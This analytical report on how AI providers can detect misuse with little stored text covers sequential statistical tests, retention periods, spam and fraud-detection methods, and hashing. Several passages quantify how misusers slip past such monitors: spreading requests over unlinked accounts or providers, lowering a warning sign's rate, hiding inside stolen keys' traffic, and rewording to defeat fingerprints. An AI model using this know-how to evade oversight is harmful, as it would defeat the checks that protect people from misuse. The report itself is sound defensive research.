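At the other extreme, people come back after a provider bans them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes new accounts linked to a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed in October 2024. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. To recognise a returning group, a provider has to keep some information about it for a year or more, but this could be a description of how the group works rather than anyone's conversations.

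These cases are a poor guide to how long misuse usually lasts. They leave out campaigns that no provider has detected, which are probably quieter or slower than the ones in the table. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it had found them through its own automated checks and investigations, so that sample also leaves out undetected misuse. Anthropic learned of at least two influence operations in the September report from outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI, which suggests that its monitors had missed them.

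The published periods are also often just the days that investigators counted. Anthropic doesn't explain why it counted 10 days in one case and 20 in another, and it seldom gives the date when misuse began. The cases do show that some misuse lasts for weeks and that the number of requests per account varies greatly.

### Adding up weak evidence

The mathematics of how long to watch comes from factory inspection. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald wanted inspectors to test as few items as possible before accepting or rejecting a batch. Instead of fixing the sample size in advance, his method, the sequential probability ratio test, checks after each item whether the evidence is already strong enough. Applied to an AI account, it works as follows:

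1. The provider chooses a warning sign and estimates how often it appears in ordinary users' requests and in misusers' requests.
2. When a request arrives, software checks for the sign. It divides the probability of that result for a misuser by its probability for an ordinary user, and takes the logarithm. The answer is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the result points towards misuse and negative if it points away.
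3. The software adds this number to the account's running total.
4. If the total reaches an upper threshold, an alarm sounds. If it falls to a lower threshold, the software clears the account. Otherwise it waits for the next request.

Suppose the sign is that a request touches on hiding someone's identity, and that it appears in 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of a misuser's. A request with the sign adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.609, and a request without it adds ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085. It therefore takes about nineteen requests without the sign to cancel one request with it.

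The provider wants to flag only one ordinary account in a million and to catch 90% of misusers. Wald's formulas then put the upper threshold at ln(0.9/0.000001), which is 13.71, and the lower one at about ln(0.1), which is −2.30. A misuser's total rises by an average of 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.085, or about 0.0843 per request. It ends at the upper threshold 90% of the time and at the lower one 10% of the time, so its average final value is 0.9 × 13.71 − 0.1 × 2.30, or 12.11. Dividing 12.11 by 0.0843 gives about 144 requests on average. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the last request usually carries the total a little past the threshold.)

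In 144 requests, an ordinary user would show the sign about three times and a misuser about fourteen. That difference is convincing, but collecting 144 requests takes 3 days from someone who sends 50 a day and 29 days from someone who sends 5. If the slower misuser spreads those 5 daily requests over ten accounts that the provider can't link, each account sends one request every two days and takes about 290 days to reach 144. The first of the ten accounts to set off an alarm would probably do so after about five months, which might lead investigators to the others.

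The strength of the sign affects the window's length even more than the number of accounts does. The table uses the same error rates and varies only how often the sign appears in a misuser's requests.

| Share of a misuser's requests with the sign | Average requests needed | At 50 a day | At 5 a day | At 5 a day over ten unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 1,530 | 31 days | 10 months | Over 8 years |
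| 10% | 144 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 30% | 21 | Half a day | 4 days | 6 weeks |

Tolerating many more false alarms shortens the detection window only modestly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate. If the provider accepted one false alarm per thousand ordinary accounts instead of one per million, the average would fall from 144 requests to about 70. With a million customers, the provider would then flag about a thousand innocent people instead of one.

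Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. A provider using this test that wants to detect a misuser sooner at the same error rates therefore has to find a sign that better distinguishes misuse from ordinary use, or link more of the misuser's requests.

Linking requests is harder when an attacker uses several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Someone who splits their requests equally between two providers doubles the time each provider needs to detect the misuse, and neither can link the two halves without the other's help.

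### Misuse that starts partway through

Wald's test assumes that an account is good or bad from its first request, but real accounts change. Anthropic describes a small Russian team that opened accounts in late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start using Claude to build software for an attack drone swarm until mid-May. Eight of the team's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work.

Wald's test would work badly for such an account. An ordinary user's total falls by about 0.051 per request, so the software clears the account after about 45 requests and stops monitoring it. If the software kept adding to the total instead, 1,000 ordinary requests would bring it down to about −51. Someone who then turned to misuse would need about 770 more requests to reach the alarm threshold, so months of honest use would delay detection of later misuse.

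The British statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, now known as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It uses the same additions but never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ)

Here *S*ₙ is the total after request number *n*, and *x*ₙ is that request's log-likelihood ratio. Honest behaviour can lower the total to zero but no further, so it can't offset misuse that starts later. With the same sign and threshold, CUSUM detects misuse about 160 requests after the misuse starts, however long the account behaved well before. At 5 requests a day, that takes about a month.

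CUSUM monitors every account indefinitely, so even an ordinary account would eventually trigger a false alarm if it stayed open long enough. The useful measure is therefore the false alarm rate. At a threshold of 13.71, an ordinary account sends at least 900,000 requests on average between false alarms. A provider with a million ordinary customers, each sending 5 requests a day, should expect at most about six false alarms a day, which a small team could review.

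Stolen keys are harder to detect because the owner's legitimate requests continue alongside the thief's. In the example, CUSUM's total tends to rise only if more than about 5% of an account's requests show the sign. If 10% of the thief's requests and 2% of the owner's show it, the thief has to send at least 38% of the traffic to reach that level. Below that share, the total keeps drifting back to zero, so a longer window doesn't help.

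Attackers already mix traffic in this way. The hacktivist's software rotated between stolen keys so that his requests blended in with the owners'. Anthropic found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To detect a minority of bad requests in a busy account, a monitor first has to sort the account's requests into groups, for example by network address, time of day or the software that sent them, and keep a total for each group.

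### When requests are not independent

All these figures assume that requests are independent, meaning that for misusers and ordinary users alike, a sign in one request doesn't make a sign in the next more likely. Real conversations often break this assumption. A novelist who asks how a fugitive would hide her identity will probably ask five more questions about it. Nine signs in a row set off the alarm. If an ordinary user's requests were independent, the chance of any particular nine all showing the sign would be about one in two quadrillion, but nine in a row are quite likely in a long conversation about a fugitive.

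A monitor can reduce this problem by counting each sign only once per conversation. Brown and colleagues likewise found that extra text within one conversation soon stopped helping. But this also slows the test, because a misuser who sends thirty requests in one conversation provides one piece of evidence instead of thirty.

Differences between honest users cause more trouble. The 2% figure is an average over all ordinary users, and some have jobs that produce the sign much more often. Suppose one honest customer in a hundred is a privacy lawyer, a fraud investigator or someone else whose requests show it 10% of the time. The test can't distinguish these people from misusers, so it will flag about 90% of them. Among a million customers, that makes about 9,000 false alarms, instead of the one expected from the formula. More data makes this worse, because it adds evidence that the privacy lawyer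 doesn't behave like an average customer.

The provider could compare each customer with others in the same line of work, but it would then have to know the customer's occupation. Comparing each customer with their own past would require keeping a longer record of normal behaviour, and would miss anyone who had misused the model from the start.

Finally, the provider has to estimate the 2% and the 10%. It can measure the sign in ordinary traffic fairly well, but its figure for misusers comes from people it has already caught. Attackers who learn what the sign is will avoid it. According to the table above, an attacker who reduced the sign from 10% to 4% of requests could send ten times as many requests before a monitor designed for the new rate caught them. The figure of 144 is therefore useful for comparing designs, but not as a forecast.

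### A long memory without stored text

The software in these examples checks each request for the sign once, when it arrives, and updates the account's total. Each total is a single number, so the totals for a million accounts take up about eight megabytes. A provider could therefore delete every conversation within minutes and still combine evidence over 290 days.

The detection window and the retention period are separate choices. Some misuse takes months to become visible, and people often cite this as a reason to keep users' text. By itself, though, it only justifies keeping a running total over that period. Card-fraud systems likewise rely on running summaries of each card's recent spending.

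Totals can also help if the provider discovers after a month that ten accounts belong to one group. The provider can then combine their totals instead of starting again. It should require stronger evidence than for a single account, because choosing which accounts to combine after seeing their totals can make an innocent group look guilty.

The total is still a derived record about a person. A high total marks that person as a suspect, perhaps wrongly, so it would interest a court or an intruder. Keeping totals for a year also adds to what the provider knows about every user, a loss of privacy that differential privacy is meant to measure.

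### Signs that nobody knew to look for

The strongest argument for keeping text is that a total can be used to answer only one question, which the provider had to choose in advance. Suppose investigators learn in September that a fraud ring always asks for invoices in an unusual layout. If the provider has kept the text, it can search the summer's requests for that layout. If it has kept only a total based on some other sign, it can look for the layout only in requests that arrive after the discovery.

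Investigators keep learning new signs of misuse. Anthropic reports that it has repeatedly turned what it learned from investigations into new automated checks. For example, it found that one developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Nobody could have written a check for those methods before the developer found them.

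The most revealing text may look harmless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in a covert influence operation who asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed how the operation tried to avoid exposure. A monitor designed to count political propaganda would not have flagged those requests and would have kept nothing from them.

Attackers also change their behavior quickly. During a distillation campaign, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A running total of evidence from the old pattern might have missed the new one.

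Stored text has made at least one wide search possible. In its September report, Anthropic says it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both good and harmful uses. An analyst could hardly have answered such an open question with a single number chosen in advance.

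More detailed derived records, such as labels or embeddings, would allow some later searches, but only if they happened to capture the relevant detail, such as the layout of an invoice. The more searches a record supports, the closer it comes to being as sensitive as the original text.

### What 7, 30 or 90 days of text would buy

The worked example lets us quantify this choice. Suppose a provider discovers a new sign today and searches all the text it still has. As before, the sign appears in 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of a misuser's.

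| Text kept | Slowest misuser with 144 requests on file | Requests on file from someone who sends 5 a day | Further wait for that person to reach 144 | Text exposed in a theft, compared with 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0 | 29 days | None |
| 7 days | 21 requests a day | 35 | 22 days | 1× |
| 30 days | 5 requests a day | 150 | None | 4× |
| 90 days | 1.6 requests a day | 450 | None | 13× |

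Extending the window from 7 days to 30 helps a lot, because it then covers people who use a model at an ordinary working pace. Another 60 days mostly adds people who send two to four requests a day, and it triples the amount of text that a thief could copy or a court could demand. None of these periods is enough to detect someone who spreads 5 requests a day over ten unlinked accounts, since even 90 days would leave only 45 requests on file from each account, less than a third of what the test needs. If the provider could link the accounts, 30 days would be enough. Better linking would therefore help more in this case than longer storage, although it has privacy drawbacks of its own.

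The documented campaigns roughly support the same conclusion. With 7 days of text, investigators who discovered the stolen key at the end of its three weeks of misuse would have seen only the last third. With 30 days, they would have seen all of it, nearly all of the hacktivist's month, and the last two-thirds of the 45 days in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. They would have needed about 90 days to compare the drone team's first weeks of weapons work with its earlier, ordinary work. But these are only the campaigns that someone found, and slower ones that would support keeping 90 days of text may have gone undetected.

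A provider could delete most text early and use each account's running total to decide whose text to keep longer. In the example, a misuser's total passes 5 after about 60 requests, which is 12 days at 5 a day. In a single run of Wald's test, fewer than one ordinary account in 148 ever gets that high. If the provider preserved text only from accounts above that level, a 30-day rule would capture this misuser's campaign from its first request, while a 7-day rule would lose the first five days. This protects only against signs the provider already knows, because an account that shows none of them would still have its text deleted on schedule.

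Anthropic similarly keeps text longer if its automated systems have flagged it, for the models its 30-day policy covers. The company explains why it keeps data for some time, but not why it chose 30 days rather than 7 or 90. No provider appears to have published evidence for the period it chose.

The 30-day search that found 35 research efforts is the closest thing to such evidence, but Anthropic hasn't said how many it would have found with one week of text or with three months. A provider could answer that without naming any customer by publishing, for each campaign it finds, the age of the oldest request investigators needed to read and whether a derived record would have worked as well.

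## What do fraud and spam detection show?

AI providers have published little about how much misuse they could catch without stored text. Email operators, messaging services, social networks and banks have published more, because they have spent decades looking for campaigns spread over many messages, accounts or payments. They often work with little content, such as a checksum, a timestamp or the amount of a payment. Their methods work well when an offender has to repeat something thousands of times, or when a victim eventually complains. Some AI misuse involves such repetition, a victim who complains, or both, but the most feared misuse may involve neither.

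### Counting copies of an email

A spammer sends the same advertisement to millions of people, but each mail server sees only the copies addressed to its own users. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC), in use since late 2000, lets mail servers add up what they see without showing each other any mail. According to DCC's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, it works as follows:

1. When a message arrives, the recipient's mail server computes several checksums, which are short numbers derived from the message, and sends them to a DCC server.
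2. The DCC server adds this report to its totals and replies with the number of recipients whose mail had each checksum.
3. If a total is above a threshold that the mail server's operator chose, and the message doesn't come from an approved bulk sender, the mail server can log, discard or reject it.

The reports are small, at about 100 bytes of traffic per message by DCC's estimate, or 10 megabytes a day for a mail system that handles 100,000 messages.

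Slamming Spam's *Distributed Checksum Filtering* explains that two similar systems, Vipul's Razor and Pyzor, exchange checksums only for spam, whereas DCC exchanges checksums and counts for all messages. A shared list of spam contains no record of ordinary correspondence, but it can't help with a new mailing until someone has identified it as spam. DCC can detect a new mailing from its volume alone, but to do so it has to collect a fingerprint of everybody's mail.

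DCC also measures only volume. People who complain to DCC about false positives are told that the messages are probably newsletters and mailing lists they signed up for, which are bulk mail too. Even automatic replies to spam reports can trigger it, because some internet companies have sent millions of them. To deal with this, DCC has each recipient list the bulk mail they want. An AI provider that counted identical prompts would have the same problem, since thousands of people copy a popular prompt from the same tutorial, and a company's software may send the same instructions with every request. But a prompt has no recipient who can say they never asked for it, as an unwanted email does. DCC also can't compute its main checksums for very short messages, and many prompts are a single line.

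### How spammers escaped the count

An ordinary checksum changes completely if one character of the text changes. DCC therefore uses "fuzzy" checksums, which ignore parts of a message that spammers tend to vary. Its operators say these parts include many personal greetings and "hash busters", the random strings spammers add to make each copy different. The developers have revised the checksums as spam has changed.

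*The medium or the message?* (Cosoi, 2006) describes how spammers also began putting advertisements in pictures. A little random noise made almost every picture unique while leaving it perfectly readable. Within a year, image spam rose from about 10% of all spam to between 30% and 40%, and detection rates fell.

Researchers disagreed about how well a better fingerprint could withstand spammers' changes to their emails. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection*, by Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, proposed reducing each email to 256 bits so that similar emails get mostly the same bits. It counted two emails as a match if at least 182 bits agreed, and concluded that the method coped well with these changes and very rarely confused unrelated mail. *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection*, by Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008), repeated the main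 test, then added somewhat more random text than the first team had tried. With that extra text, the average pair of copies no longer reached 182 matching bits.

They also found many more false matches. A legitimate email matched about 2% of the unrelated emails in the database, or about 7.5% when the fingerprint included the email's technical headers. The experiment was small, comparing 50 legitimate emails against 100 stored ones, but even at a 2% rate, a legitimate email would appear to have about 200 copies in a database of 10,000 unrelated messages. Requiring 218 matching bits cut the false matches by almost a factor of ten, but this still left too many for practical use and made it easier for spammers to escape detection by adding text.

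Taking several fingerprints from each email, each covering a random stretch of 60 characters, helped detection hold up well against added text. A spammer who pads a message with rubbish leaves most of the original stretches intact, so two copies still have some part in common. Sarafijanovic and colleagues report about as many false matches as before. This method is worse for privacy, because a 60-character fingerprint describes one sentence rather than a whole message.

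All these tests involved random characters or noise, which leave the spammer's own words in place. Checksums are a good defence against this kind of copying, but someone can use a language model to reword every copy, and no fingerprint based on shared strings of letters will connect the results.

### Finding bulk senders without reading messages

WhatsApp can't count copies of a message on its servers, because messages are encrypted and only the sender and recipient can read them. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company finds bulk senders from their accounts' behavior.

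WhatsApp's checks begin at registration. It requires a phone number, and SIM cards are awkward to buy by the thousand. Its software checks whether anyone has recently abused a similar number and whether the computer network has a history of suspicious activity. Once an account is active, the software checks how fast it sends messages and whom it contacts. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive, and WhatsApp bans it automatically. A new account that writes to dozens of people who don't have its number might belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new phone, so the software also considers how suspicious the registration looked.

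Another check uses the typing indicator. Spammers' programs often send messages without triggering it, so an account that keeps sending messages without ever appearing to type is probably automated.

In the three months before February 2019, WhatsApp banned more than two million accounts a month, or roughly one for every 750 active users. It made about 20% of these bans at registration, before the account had sent anything, and over 75% without a recent user report. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

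These figures show that a company can act on a huge scale without reading messages. WhatsApp doesn't estimate how many abusive accounts it missed, so the figures don't reveal what share of abuse it catches. It calls mistaken bans rare but gives no number. The system does use some content. When users report an account, WhatsApp's software analyses the reports and uses what it learns to catch similar accounts sooner. In WhatsApp's example, a model trained on accounts that it used to catch after 50 messages can catch similar attempts much faster.

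Much of this would work for an AI provider, which could look for accounts opened in bulk, networks with a bad history and sudden bursts of activity without keeping any prompts. However, WhatsApp's strongest sign of abuse is automation, which its rules forbid, whereas AI providers sell automated access. A business customer's software may send hundreds of requests a minute, with no typing, from the day the account opens. Speed would still be a useful sign of abuse on a personal chatbot subscription, but it is very weak evidence against an API customer.

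### Accounts that act in step

A spammer with thousands of accounts can use each one slowly enough to look normal. Facebook dealt with this by comparing accounts with each other. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) looked for people who sell "Likes" to companies that want their Facebook Pages to appear popular. The seller has to deliver hundreds of Likes to each customer from a limited number of accounts, so the same accounts like the same Pages at about the same times.

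CopyCatch searches for groups of accounts that liked the same Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short period. It sets a minimum for both the number of accounts and the number of shared Pages. One shared Like doesn't suggest coordination, since millions of people like the same singer, but 200 strangers all liking the same ten small businesses, each within the same few hours, is much harder to explain as coincidence. The method needs only a list of who liked what and when, according to *CopyCatch*, and Facebook used it across more than a billion users.

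It also limits what an attacker can gain. A seller can stay below the thresholds by spreading the Likes over more accounts or more time, but each account then earns less. The researchers could calculate the most Likes that a given number of accounts could produce without forming a suspicious group. Very few methods for detecting AI misuse provide such a limit.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to other actions in a system called SynchroTrap. It treats two actions as matching if they involve the same thing, such as a Page or a network address, and happen close together in time. It measures the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of matches by the total number of actions they took, counting each matching pair once. If two accounts each took ten actions and eight of them match,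 the similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. Two ordinary users with one match out of ten would score 1/19, or 0.05. SynchroTrap then joins similar pairs into larger groups and looks for groups whose actions keep matching over a sustained period.

Cao and colleagues designed SynchroTrap to find both fake accounts and real accounts that attackers had taken over. Facebook and Instagram used it for five purposes, including finding suspicious logins and photo uploads. In one month it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns.

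Attackers can respond by making their accounts do ordinary things too. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, presents FRAUDAR, an algorithm designed to resist this. It gives little weight to connections with popular items, so a fake account gains almost nothing by following celebrities. It then searches for groups that are still unusually tightly connected. In a network of 1.47 billion Twitter follows, it picked out more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

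The same approach could catch the distillation campaigns described earlier. Moonshot's accounts were each quiet, but someone was directing them together, so they probably started, stopped and changed subject at similar times. Requests to a chatbot have no public target like a Facebook Page, so the provider would have to match accounts on something else, such as network address, payment method, choice of model or a hash of the prompt's opening lines. This matching would also find many innocent groups, such as a company's staff who start work at the same time on the same network, or a class whose students may all ask about the same essay the night before it is due.

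None of these systems stores private messages, but the records they use are sensitive. A year of someone's Likes can reveal their politics or religion, and a log of network addresses shows roughly where they have been.

### How many days of card payments to remember

A single card payment seldom looks fraudulent, so a bank's software compares it with a summary of the card's recent activity. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of two payments made almost simultaneously in distant places, which are suspicious only when seen together. It also notes that the number of payments in a period may reveal more than the details of any one of them.

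Whitrow and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2009. For each new payment, software takes the card's payments over a set number of preceding hours, groups them by type, merchant or country, and records their number and total value. In tests on real data, these totals improved detection in many cases but not all, and the length of the period made a large difference. *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016) reports that Whitrow's team used periods of 24, 60 and 168 hours (one week).

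Longer periods are not always better. Each additional payment adds less information than the one before, and Whitrow's team doubted that 101 payments would be more informative than 100. Customers' habits also change, so older payments are a worse guide to what is normal now. A long period can also hide a burst of payments. Suppose a customer usually makes two payments a week and a thief makes six in a day. In a 24-hour total, six payments stand out against the usual zero or one. In a 30-day total, the thief raises the count from about nine to about fifteen, as a holiday might.

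According to *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, researchers have not agreed on the best period over which to total transactions, and usually choose days, weeks or months by rule of thumb. A bank can compute totals over several periods at once and let its software learn which ones matter. An AI provider could do the same with counts of requests.

The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the period the totals cover. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues added the times of day at which each customer usually pays. An ordinary average would put the typical shopping time of someone who shops at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. at noon, so they placed the times around a 24-hour clock face and fitted a curve to them. The software could then check whether a new payment fell within the customer's usual hours. On data from a large European card processor, this raised savings by an average of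 13%.

A detector can also keep totals for things other than people. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) uses 24-hour totals for each payment terminal as well as for each cardholder. A dishonest shop or a tampered terminal may affect a hundred cards once each, a pattern that no single cardholder's history would show. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be a total for each network, reseller or piece of software.

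Short time windows work for detecting card theft partly because thieves hurry to spend as much as they can before the owner notices the payments and the bank blocks the card. Someone using a stolen AI key has a similar reason to hurry. But the success of 24-hour totals at banks is no reason to expect them to catch someone who opened their own account to plan an attack over six months, because that person doesn't face the same time pressure.

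### Waiting for someone to confirm the fraud

Banks eventually learn whether a payment was fraudulent, when the customer disputes it or an investigator phones the customer to ask. These answers provide the labels for training fraud-detection software, but they take time to collect. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* leaves a gap of seven days between its training data and its test data, because investigators need about a week to check alerts.

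The delay matters because thieves change their methods. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) point out that investigators check only a small number of payments promptly, while most research assumes that every payment is correctly labelled straight away. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) compared training a single system on both the investigators' quick answers and the later labels with training a separate system on each and combining their scores. On two sets of real card payments, using separate systems substantially increased the share of alerts that were correct. The researchers attribute this to a faster reaction to new kinds of fraud, since the few recent answers are no longer outweighed by the many old ones.

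Banks therefore need to keep data for two different lengths of time. A 24-hour total may be enough to raise an alert, but the bank has to keep a record of the card's past totals until someone confirms or denies the fraud, so that it can match that label to the card's activity. An AI provider has the same need if it learns of an influence operation from an outside tip months later.

Banks can also decide how many false alarms to accept by comparing costs in money. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues count a fixed cost for every alert and the full payment amount for every missed fraud. Suppose customers would lose €100,000 to fraud without detection software, and the software stops €60,000 of it while raising 1,000 alerts that cost €5 each to check. The savings are €55,000, or 55% of the possible loss. An AI provider can estimate what it costs to review an alert, but has no comparable figure for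 the harm of helping someone with a few steps of making a weapon.

### Pooling data between banks

Money launderers move money through several banks so that no bank sees the whole route. Project Aurora, published in 2023 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, used artificial payments containing money-laundering schemes to compare monitoring by one bank with monitoring across a country and across borders. The joint methods found up to three times as many complex schemes as the usual approach and cut false positives by up to 80%. However, some of the improvement came from better software rather than sharing, because the usual approach applied fixed rules inside one bank, while the joint methods used machine learning on networks of payments.

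Project Hertha, which the BIS ran with the Bank of England and published in 2025, gives a more modest estimate. It tested how much a payment system could add to banks' own monitoring while using as few details of each payment as possible. On artificial data, the extra analysis helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts than they would have alone. The gain was 26% for kinds of crime that were new to the software. Hertha is probably the better guide for AI providers, because it started with banks that already had reasonable monitoring.

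In 2022 and 2023, the British and American governments ran a prize competition that addressed the privacy problem. In the financial crime part, teams looked for suspicious payments in artificial data modelled on Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Swift held the payment records and the banks held the account details, and the teams had to train a shared detector without either side handing over its data. The judges scored accuracy and efficiency as well as privacy, because protecting data usually makes a detector less accurate and less efficient. Expert teams then attacked the finalists' systems to test the protection.

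When misuse is split between AI companies, each company has only part of the evidence, as each bank does in money laundering. But banks already agree on what to record about a payment. Every card payment has an amount, a time, a merchant and a country, and international reporting standards make these records much alike. Two AI companies would have to agree on what to compute from a conversation before they could compare anything.

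### Which AI misuse resembles spam or fraud

The older methods rely on some mix of volume, repetition and complaints, each of which has an economic or practical cause. Spammers earn so little per message that they must send enormous numbers to profit, and WhatsApp describes its fast bans as a way to make each attempt cost more than it earns. People who sell Likes have to reuse accounts. Customers whose cards are stolen complain because they want their money back. How well these methods transfer to AI misuse depends on whether the same pressures apply to the people misusing the model.

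| Misuse | What repeats | Who might complain | Closest older problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk scams | Message templates and lists of targets | People who receive the messages or lose money | Spam |
| Mass extraction of a model's answers | Patterns of prompts, and accounts acting together | Nobody outside the provider | Sale of Likes |
| Resold access | Registration, payment and network details | Owners of any stolen accounts | Bulk registration on WhatsApp |
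| Use of a stolen key | Little, but it differs from the owner's habits | The owner, who gets the bill | Card fraud |
| Fraudulent job applications | Some documents, under different names | Employers, perhaps months later | Money laundering |
| One group's weapons research | Often only the subject | Nobody | None |

Bulk scams are the easiest case to detect because the scammer needs many messages and the recipients can complain. They usually complain to the messaging service, not to the company whose model wrote the text, so the two companies have to share information. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI did this to disrupt a scam centre in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to write opening messages that led people into WhatsApp chats.

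Mass extraction has no outside victim, but it involves a large volume of requests, as in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Methods like SynchroTrap should therefore detect it well without any stored text. They should also find resellers who open accounts in bulk, but they would not reveal what the resellers' customers do, and one of those customers might be the person the provider most needs to find.

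Misuse of stolen API keys is the kind of AI misuse most like card fraud. The account has an honest owner, so a provider can compare new requests with the account's history and ask the owner whether they made them. Banks settle most card fraud cases by asking the customer. Asking doesn't help when the suspect opened the account, because they will say the requests were theirs.

Influence operations may reuse themes and accounts, but people often run them by hand and vary what they write. *TrollMagnifier*, a study of state-sponsored accounts on Reddit, describes such accounts as harder to detect than the automated accounts used for spam and fraud.

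Weapons research by one small group has almost none of the features that made the older methods work. The bird flu researcher sent many messages, but in a long scientific project each message tends to continue from the last. There was no repeated template to count, no large group of accounts to compare and no customer to dispute a charge. The Las Vegas bomber did not even need to send many messages. A few answers can be so valuable to such a person that the price of an account is no deterrent, and if the plan succeeds, the first complaint comes after the attack. Detecting this kind of misuse depends on the meaning of the requests, so any record that replaces the text has to preserve some of it.

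## Can hashes replace stored text?

Hashes can replace stored text for detecting repetition, such as a jailbreak sent three hundred times with small changes, or a prompt copied from one account to another. They can't connect the parts of a task split across requests, because the parts don't resemble one another. Embeddings can connect texts by meaning, but they preserve so much of it that software can often turn them back into the original words.

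### Exact hashes and how to reverse them

A hash function, like an ordinary checksum, produces fingerprints that match only when two texts are identical. These fingerprints are typically 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to calculate the text from them. A provider could therefore hash each refused prompt, delete the text and still recognise the prompt if another account sends it word for word.

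Anyone who obtains the hashes can guess at the original text, hash each guess and look for a match. Suppose a thief suspects that some prompts begin "Write a cover letter for" and end with a name. A million names and a hundred versions of the wording give 100 million candidates. An ordinary graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so it could test them all in a tenth of a second. This attack can reveal a short question about the symptoms of HIV, but not a 300-word letter in someone's own words, because nobody could guess all of it.

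A keyed hash mixes a secret number, the key, into the text before hashing it. A thief without the key can't hash a guess to check it against the stored hashes. Websites similarly mix a different random value (a "salt") into each password before hashing it. A monitor can't use a different salt for each prompt, because identical prompts would then no longer match. It has to use one key for all its hashes, and whoever holds that key can check whether any text they guess is among them.

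The provider holds the key used to compute the hashes, so an employee with access to it could check whether a colleague had asked about a particular illness. A court could also order the company to hash a sentence and name the accounts that sent it. An intruder who steals both the key and the hashes can test guesses as easily as if there were no key. Even without the key, the intruder can see which accounts sent the same text and how often.

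Replacing the key every month and destroying the old one would stop anyone from testing guesses against older hashes. But, as with monthly pseudonyms, the monitor couldn't match new prompts to ones sent before the key changed.

### Fingerprints that survive small changes

Someone can defeat an exact hash by adding a comma. Similarity hashes tolerate small changes, as the fuzzy checksums in spam filters do. One widely used kind, MinHash, works as follows:

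1. Software splits a text into overlapping runs of, say, three words. "Write a cover letter for a nursing job" contains six, from "write a cover" to "a nursing job".
2. A hash function gives each run a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with 100 different hash functions, keeps the resulting 100 numbers as the text's signature, and deletes the text.
4. To compare two texts, it counts how many of their 100 numbers agree.

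This count estimates the texts' similarity, *s*, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs across both. Changing "nursing" to "teaching" in the example leaves four shared runs out of eight, so *s* is 0.5. A given hash function is equally likely to give any of the eight runs the smallest number, and the two texts' smallest numbers agree only if both texts contain that run. The chance of agreement is therefore *s*, so about 50 of the 100 numbers should agree.

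Comparing each new signature with every stored one would be slow. Software instead divides the numbers into *b* bands of *r* numbers each, and retrieves only the stored texts that agree on every number in at least one band. All the numbers in a band agree with probability *s*^*r*. The chance that none of the *b* bands agrees is (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so the chance of a match is:

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

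With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the chance of a match rises steeply as similarity increases from 0.3 to 0.8. The table's examples assume three-word runs and changes spread evenly through the text.

| Similarity | Example | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | A 100-word prompt with one word changed | Over 99.99% |
| 0.8 | A 100-word prompt with three or four words changed | 99.96% |
| 0.5 | An 8-word prompt with one word changed | 47% |
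| 0.3 | A 100-word prompt with 17 or 18 words changed | About 5% |
| 0.1 | A 100-word prompt with 27 words changed | 0.02% |

The method is therefore good at finding lightly edited copies of long prompts but unreliable for short ones, and anyone can easily evade it by changing a quarter of the words.

Unlikely matches also add up in a large store. If a million stored prompts each have a similarity of 0.1 to a new one, about 200 will match it in some band. A second check on the whole signature removes most of these. *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) uses this method to search for near-copies among neural network designs. It uses signatures of 256 numbers, retrieves candidates at a similarity of about 0.85, and counts only pairs above 0.90 as near-duplicates.

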